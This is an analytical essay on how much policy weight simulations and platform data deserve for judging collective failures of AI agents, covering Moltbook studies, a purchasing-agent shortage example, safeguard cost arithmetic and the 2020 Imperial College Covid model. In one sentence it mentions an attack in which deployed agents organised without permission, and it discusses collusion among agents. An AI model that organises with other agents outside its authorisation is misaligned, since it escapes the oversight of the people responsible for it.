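A Moltbook post with ten times as many comments as another has about six times as many upvotes, whereas on Reddit it would have about ten times as many.

De Marzo and colleagues suggest that universal mechanisms may govern attention among both people and AI agents. The similarity between the two is weak evidence for this because, as Epstein's work shows, many different rules can produce the same pattern. Moltbook copies Reddit's design, including a feed that can rank posts by score. This ranking could concentrate attention on a few posts whether people or agents are reading. The language models behind the agents have probably also learned from human discussions on similar sites.

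It is also unclear how much of the activity is autonomous. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) describes the agents as communicating and organising without continuous human guidance. But De Marzo and colleagues cite an investigation by the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered accounts. The site had no way to verify that an account was acting autonomously. Even real agents follow instructions that their owners wrote. According to Simon, the study that found Moltbook's conversations hollow also found that they improved when those instructions changed.

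### Joining platform data to simulations

In *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies*, Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026) try to explain why 93.5% of posts in their Moltbook data received no reply. They argue that a few very active accounts dominate the discussions, so groups form in name only and shared norms can't spread.

The researchers score each discussion by how equal its members' overall activity is. A score near 0 means one member dominates, and 1 means all are equally active. Moltbook averages 0.41, and Reddit, the human platform most like it, scores 0.52. They base their main argument on a wider gap, between Moltbook and the 0.69 measured for people at a conference who wore sensors that recorded face-to-face contact.

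They combine this score, H, with three other measures:

Φ = c × (1 + 2J) × (1 + V²) × H

Here c is how often agents who meet in pairs also meet as a group of three, J is how much agents' circles of contacts overlap, and V is how unevenly agents take part. In their equations, a norm can spread suddenly through groups only if Φ is above a threshold. They put Φ at 0.65 for Moltbook, below the threshold, and at 1.25 for the conference, above it. This conclusion depends on the other parameters. Of the 500 combinations they tried, only 31% allowed sudden shifts at the conference but not on Moltbook.

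To test the role of structure, Lu and colleagues ran 1,040 simulations of 100 rule-based agents, varying how the agents met and how many followed a norm at the start. The table gives the results for runs in which 5% of agents followed the norm at the start.

| How agents met | When an agent adopted the norm | Average share following it at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 5% chance after meeting a follower | 91% |
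| Pairs in which both were willing to meet | 5% chance after meeting a follower | 92% |
| Groups of three | Always, if both others followed it | 1.6% |
| Groups of five | Always, if all four others followed it; 30% chance if most did | 0.3% |

For groups of three, starting with 15% instead of 5% raised the final share to 97%, so these simulations have a tipping point. Lu and colleagues say they changed only the structure of the interactions and kept the agents' strategy rules fixed. But the table shows they also changed the rule for adopting the norm, so they can't attribute the difference to structure alone. The results also fit poorly with their account of Moltbook, because from a 5% start the norm spread best among agents that met only in pairs.

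In separate experiments with 22 language models, the researchers decided which agents would talk to one another, so the structural scores were nearly identical across models. But the share of agents that adopted a norm ranged from almost none to almost all under the same conditions, which suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal.

The link back to Moltbook is weaker still. Lu and colleagues calculate that more than 30% of its agents would have to adopt a norm before it could spread, but they compare this with the 6.5% of posts that received a reply, which doesn't measure how many agents adopted a norm. A better test would be to follow particular norms on Moltbook and record how many agents had adopted each one before it spread or died out.

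Such a test would also have to deal with fake accounts. The researchers flagged 66.1% of active accounts as possible puppets because they showed at least one suspicious sign, such as posting several times less than a second apart. When they required two signs, the share fell to 37%. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether Moltbook's structure comes from the agents or from its feed, notifications and ranking. To tell, they say, they would need data from a second AI platform with a different design.

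## How much weight each kind of result deserves in policy

No forecasts of collective failure among AI agents have a track record of accuracy yet. Governments and companies that have to decide now must rely on possibility proofs, a few conditional predictions and a handful of incidents, which are enough evidence for only some decisions.

### Decisions that each result can support

Suppose a regulator reads about the simulation in which forty purchasing agents emptied the warehouse. She doesn't know whether a real shortage is likely, but she can ask the developer to test its agents in groups and the wholesaler to watch for many pharmacies raising their orders after a late delivery. She can also require developers to report such episodes and how many sites use their agents, so that someone can work out how common the episodes are.

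A possibility proof also allows her to reject an argument. Some AI companies plan to justify releases with a safety case. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. If the safety case for the purchasing agents infers that they are safe together because each passed its own test, one counterexample invalidates that inference. The developer then needs a different argument, perhaps that the ordering software blocks unusually large orders. Rejecting the old argument doesn't show that the agents are dangerous, and whether to keep them off the market until there is a new one depends on what would be lost by waiting.

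A conditional prediction can inform rules about the conditions it depends on. If shortages occur in nine out of ten cases when thirty pharmacies use the same agent and deliveries are two days late, the regulator can act on either condition. She might limit how many pharmacies use the same agent, or require a pharmacist to approve every order once deliveries are two days late. The second rule adds no work in ordinary weeks. Some AI companies have adopted similar "if-then commitments", promising particular safeguards once their models become capable enough.

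Ranking risks by likelihood requires more than possibility proofs. Suppose a health ministry can prepare for only one cause of drug shortages: over-ordering by AI agents, a factory fire or a cyberattack. All three are possible, so another possibility proof won't help it choose. It needs probabilities from a source whose past estimates were roughly right. An insurer's claims records may provide them for fires, but not for over-ordering by AI agents.

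### When a safeguard pays

Suppose a system for rationing the drug costs £1 million and lasts five years. A collective failure would cost £500 million, and rationing would cut that loss by 40%, or £200 million. If p is the probability of a failure within the five years, the system pays for itself on average when

p × 0.4 × £500 million > £1 million

which means that p must exceed 1/200, or 0.5%. More generally, the break-even probability is the cost of the safeguard divided by the loss it would prevent. (A wholesaler that a £500 million loss would bankrupt might sensibly pay for protection at a lower probability.)

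A possibility proof shows only that p, the probability of failure, might be above zero. The proof is consistent with a p of 0.01%, where the system saves £20,000 on average and is a waste of money, and with a p of 5%, where it saves £10 million.

Measuring p directly would take too long. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 0.5%, researchers would have to follow about 600 comparable wholesalers for five years and see no failures. A single failure among 50 wholesalers wouldn't show that p is above 0.5%, because even if p were only 0.1%, there would be about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing at least one.

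It is easier to estimate P(F | C) and P(C) separately. As before, their product is p if the failure never happens without the conditions. Suppose sales figures and delivery records put P(C) at 10%. The system is then worth buying if P(F | C) is above 5%, and a simulation can help the researcher judge whether it is clearly above or below that threshold. Fifty-nine runs without a shortage would suggest that the simulator's rate is below 5%. If 27 of 30 runs ended in a shortage, the simulator's rate would have to be about 18 times the real one for the purchase to be a mistake. Comparing simulated orders with real ones after short delays could show whether an error of that size is plausible.

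The assumption that rationing would cut the loss by 40% also needs evidence. If rationing cut it by only 5%, the break-even probability would rise to 4%. Researchers can get a first estimate of the reduction by running the same simulation with and without rationing, although the result will depend on how the simulated agents respond to it.

Now suppose the wholesaler can rent the system for £1 million and has to pay only if the conditions arise. The expected cost is P(C) × £1 million, and the expected saving is P(C) × P(F | C) × £200 million. P(C) appears on both sides and cancels, leaving

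P(F | C) > 0.5%

The wholesaler no longer needs to know how likely the conditions are, so it can decide from a well-supported conditional prediction alone. This works only if somebody notices the conditions in time to switch the system on.

The regulator can use the same arithmetic to value further research. Suppose she considers p equally likely to be 2% or 0.1%. Buying the system at once gains £3 million after costs in the first case and loses £0.8 million in the second, an average gain of £1.1 million. If a study could reveal the true value first, she would buy only in the first case and gain £1.5 million on average, so the study is worth up to £400,000. But if the study takes a year and the risk is spread evenly over the five years, waiting loses a fifth of the protection. The average gain then falls to £1.1 million, the same as from buying at once, so even a free study would not be worth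 the delay.

### Precaution and its critics

One objection to matching decisions with evidence in this way is that waiting for forecasts is reckless when the harm can't be undone. The Rio Declaration of 1992 made this idea part of international environmental policy. Under the declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage.

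Some safeguards can be justified without a forecast, which is needed only to rank risks by likelihood, so this objection is not decisive. The break-even probability also falls as the possible loss grows. If the loss were £500 billion instead of £500 million, the £1 million system would be worth its cost at a probability of one in 200,000. No feasible test could show that the risk was lower than that, so a possibility proof would almost be enough to justify the system. There is more reason to act early when a loss would be permanent, because a government can stop paying for an unnecessary safeguard but can't undo the loss.

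However, the pharmacy simulation doesn't show that a shortage would cost £500 billion, or even £500 million. Multiplying an invented loss by an unknown probability doesn't give a meaningful estimate of the expected loss. Acting too early may also entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed, a problem that Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma".

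Critics of precaution also object that nobody can afford to act on every possibility. Suppose researchers simulate 300 different failures. Each could cause a loss of £500 million, and each needs its own safeguard, which costs £1 million and would cut the loss by 40%. If the true probability of each failure is 0.1%, the safeguards cost £300 million in total and prevent an average of £60 million in losses.

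Precautions can also cause failures. If agents learn that the wholesaler will ration the drug whenever stock is low, they may order early to avoid the limit. A researcher could simulate that too, and the regulator would then have one possibility proof for rationing and another against it.

If policymakers must act on every possibility a model shows, whoever builds the model can exploit that rule. A company that sells rationing software can keep commissioning simulations until one ends in a shortage, and a company that sells purchasing agents can look for settings in which the warehouse stays full and present these as evidence of safety. It would help to require both companies to report every setting they tried. Having someone else choose the settings would also help.

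These objections don't count equally against every measure. When nobody can rank the 300 possible failures, it makes sense to start with measures that work against many of them, such as incident reporting or a reliable way to switch agents off. A £1 million reporting scheme that reduced all 300 losses by 1% would save £1.5 million on average. It would also produce some of the data needed to rank the failures. Expensive safeguards against a single failure can wait for better evidence, unless the possible loss is large enough to justify them even if the failure is very unlikely.

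### The Imperial College report of March 2020

Governments have already used an agent-based model to help make major decisions. *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), usually called Report 9, simulated the Covid epidemic in Great Britain and the United States. According to the paper, published on 16 March 2020, its results had informed policymaking in Britain and elsewhere in the preceding weeks.

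The team adapted a model built for planning for pandemic influenza. Simulated people lived in households, went to school or work, and infected one another there and in the wider community. The researchers used census data for ages and household sizes, and placed schools and workplaces using data on population density and commuting. They assumed that early in the epidemic, each infected person would infect 2.4 others on average, and that 0.9% of infected people would die.

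They then simulated several policies. The figures for Great Britain in the table use the 2.4 assumption.

| Scenario | Conditions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No action | No control measures, and nobody changes their behaviour | 510,000 |
| Mitigation | Three months of isolating cases and quarantining their households, with four months of distancing for over-70s | About 250,000 |
| Suppression | Distancing for everyone, switched on and off for two years according to intensive-care cases, with other measures | 8,700–98,000 |

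The range for suppression depends on which measures the government combined and how early it introduced them. Across all the researchers' assumptions about how easily the virus spread, the range was 5,600 to 120,000 deaths. For the United States, the researchers projected 2.2 million deaths with no action and 1.1–1.2 million with mitigation.

All these figures are conditional projections. Ferguson and colleagues called the absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in behaviour "unlikely", and elsewhere they wrote that people would very probably change their behaviour even without government orders. But they used the word "predict" throughout and introduced the figure of 510,000 with "we would predict", so readers had some reason to take it as a forecast.

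Britain went into lockdown a week later, so the conditions for the 510,000 deaths never arose. Critics who call the figure a failed forecast are wrong, because the researchers didn't predict that many deaths under lockdown. Supporters of lockdown would also be wrong to credit it with saving the difference between 510,000 and the actual death toll, because many people would have stayed at home anyway.

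The suppression scenarios are also hard to check. Britain recorded more deaths over the next two years than any of them produced, but its government didn't follow the simulated rules for switching measures on and off. The simulations also didn't include the new variants and vaccines that changed the epidemic.

The figure of 510,000 deaths was uncertain even as a conditional projection. The researchers gave a 95% range of 0.4% to 1.4% for the share of infected people who would die. If total deaths rise in proportion to that share, this uncertainty alone gives a range of about 230,000 to 790,000 deaths.

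The main policy conclusion was more secure. Under the best mitigation policy, projected peak demand for intensive-care beds was at least eight times the number available, so even if the projection was four times too high, there would still have been twice as many patients as beds. The relative effectiveness of the policies also changed little when the researchers varied how easily the virus spread and how deadly it was, so, as with the rationing system, officials could compare the options without knowing the exact number of deaths.

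Officials did need to read the conditions carefully, because someone who remembered only that "closing schools works" could have chosen the wrong policy. In the simulations, adding school and university closures to the best mitigation policy lowered peak demand for beds, but the policy then prevented only about 30% of deaths instead of about half. The measures lasted only three months, and Ferguson and colleagues warned that strong temporary restrictions could leave too little immunity to prevent a second wave. Under suppression, where restrictions could return whenever cases rose, the same closures reduced deaths.

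The simulations also did not show that the benefits of suppression outweighed its harms. Ferguson and colleagues said they had not considered the economic or ethical implications, and that suppression might not succeed in the long term. A government needed other evidence to weigh those questions.

Other critics questioned the quality of the computer program. Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, in *CovidSim Report 9*, later released files for reproducing the main British results. CODECHECK, a scheme for independently rerunning the code behind research papers, issued a certificate for them. The certificate is evidence that the program produces the published numbers, but not that real people would have behaved like the simulated ones.

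### Proposals for simulations in government

Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) explain in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that cases like this are hard to settle afterwards because nobody observes what would have happened under the policy that a government didn't choose. Ordinary tests of predictive accuracy therefore can't validate that part of a simulation. Their paper, written for an April 2026 workshop on using language-model agents in policy, is about simulated people.

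Three preconditions have been proposed for using such simulations in policy. First, policymakers should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results, because the historical data behind them may reflect discrimination. Second, developers should involve the people they simulate in choosing scenarios and outcomes, instead of asking for comments once the work is finished. Third, there must be accountability through a public record of who commissioned the simulation and chose its scenarios, validation that the commissioning party doesn't control, and a formal way for affected people to challenge the result.

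The accountability rules apply equally well to simulations of AI agents. They would prevent the software companies in the pharmacy example from both commissioning a simulation and deciding whether it was good enough. The participation rule needs some adjustment, because the pharmacists and patients, not the purchasing agents, are the community with its own interests in the policy. They may also know things the modeller has missed, such as which customers can't safely wait two days for the drug.

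Luo and colleagues also warn that an imperfect result can gain authority by entering the official record, where later modellers may treat it as an established baseline. In the rationing example, a 10% chance that began as a rough guess from sales figures could easily look like a measurement once three government documents had repeated it.

In *Human-Simulation Interaction*, a paper for the same workshop, Chen (2026) argues that policymakers should use simulations to explore possibilities rather than to predict outcomes. Chen relies on a distinction drawn by the policy researcher Steve Bankes. In consolidative modelling, researchers combine what they know into one credible model and use it in place of the real system. In exploratory modelling, they accept that many models are plausible and examine how the conclusions change from one to another.

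Chen thinks language models push users towards the first approach. Someone who poses a scenario and gets a fluent story back tends to judge whether it is believable, instead of running many versions and comparing them. In exploratory work, differences between runs are useful because they show which conditions matter. A regulator could simulate order limits of 110%, 150% and 200% of normal, each with delays of one day to two weeks, and look for a limit that works tolerably well in most cases.

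This is good advice for finding weaknesses in a policy, and following it doesn't require a forecast. But exploration won't always show which policy to choose. If a strict limit works best for short delays and a loose one for long delays, the regulator still has to judge which delays are more likely. Chen also acknowledges that exploration can create false confidence as easily as insight. He argues about how people use these tools but doesn't test whether a different design would lead to better decisions.

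The best evidence from practice comes from emergency planners who checked a simulation against a real graduation ceremony. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes 16 months of work with them. The first prototype simulated 100 agents spreading rumours online during a campus lockdown. The planners thought the subject was important but doubted the tool was useful, because they couldn't check it against real conversations.

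The team then modelled an evacuation of the university's stadium. While watching the 2025 ceremony, they realised they had left out the students' families, who made up more than half the crowd. The worst congestion occurred when students went to find their families. The final version had about 13,000 agents. A language model chose each agent's destination and what it said to others, and fixed rules controlled how it moved.

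The researchers used this version to compare several plans for severe weather. When an unused exit in the north-west corner was opened, 80% of the agents left in 23% less time. Moving the coordinators who direct the crowd made little difference. The planners adopted two other proposals, which were to train coordinators to guide both nearby and distant groups and to use different procedures for different emergencies. The proposal to open the exit went to a formal feasibility review.

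The planners responded sensibly to the evidence. They can cheaply reverse a change in training if it doesn't help, whereas a new exit costs more and is harder to undo. The simulation had matched the crowd only on an ordinary day, and people may behave differently when they are afraid. Li and colleagues say they did not test whether the changes make anyone safer.

*WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, let planners change a simulated evacuation while it was running. Five preparedness professionals used it with 12,278 simulated attendees. They could move exits, rewrite announcements or ask an agent why it had run in a particular direction. They mainly used it to branch off alternative plans and compare them, and they found weaknesses they had not recognised before. The study is evidence that such a tool can prompt useful questions, but it covered only five users and one stadium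 and doesn't show that the tool's answers are right.

Developers of AI purchasing agents could likewise begin with routine deliveries, which happen every week and leave records, before simulating a shortage.

### What official assessments use

The main international assessments of AI risk make little visible use of simulated populations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 experts helped to produce, describes the evidence but makes no policy recommendations. Its table of documented reliability problems includes agents that fail to manage a shared resource because individual incentives conflict with collective welfare. The same failure occurs in the fishery experiments, but the entry doesn't specify whether it happened in a simulation or in deployment, so a policymaker could easily assume it happened in deployment.

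The accompanying text is more careful, and in it Bengio and colleagues write that agents built on the same model may fail together, but that evidence of such failures in deployed systems "remains limited". They published this in February 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face showed that deployed agents could organise without permission. Their tables of methods for identifying and assessing risks include forecasting, scenario planning and system safety analysis, which looks for hazards in the interactions between parts of a system. The tables do not include agent-based simulation, although they note that the lists are not exhaustive.

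The Cooperative AI Foundation's report on the subject is *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025). According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it identifies three ways for groups of agents to fail (miscoordination, conflict and collusion) and stresses the need for secure interaction protocols and ways to detect failures that compound. A list of failure modes is a claim about what can happen, so a possibility proof is suitable evidence for it. A possibility proof can also justify research on detecting those failures.

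*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), which draws on the seven risk factors in the report by Hammond and colleagues, says that the dynamics of groups of agents "cannot be predicted from single-agent safety evaluations". This is true of many existing tests, but too strong as a general statement. De Marzo and colleagues, for example, used individual agents' responses to different majorities to predict which groups would get stuck. Developers may learn more about groups from individual tests if those tests measure how an agent responds to other agents.

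*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes safeguards already in use, including limits in Anthropic's system for managing agents on how many can run at once in a session and how far one agent can delegate work to another. A possibility proof is a reason to have some limit, but choosing between 20 agents and 200 requires a conditional prediction about the agents in question. We can't take the number from the critical sizes in the mathematical models, because each size depends on the details of its model.

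Bengio and colleagues mention the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as one of several instruments that are making evaluation, transparency and incident reporting more standardised. They also cite it for allocating responsibility for risks within companies. A possibility proof can support requirements like these because part of their value is the information they produce about risks whose probability is unknown.

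Officials ranking AI risks currently have to rely mainly on expert judgement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts with the Delphi method, which uses a series of questionnaires to look for consensus, and included multi-agent risks as a category. One expert singled out multi-agent dynamics as raising the chance of cascading failures and loss of control. Such judgements can draw on evidence that no simulator contains, but agreement among experts doesn't show whether they are right about likelihood. If the experts also gave probabilities that specific incidents would occur by given dates, officials could eventually check these forecasts and give more weight to the experts who had been accurate.
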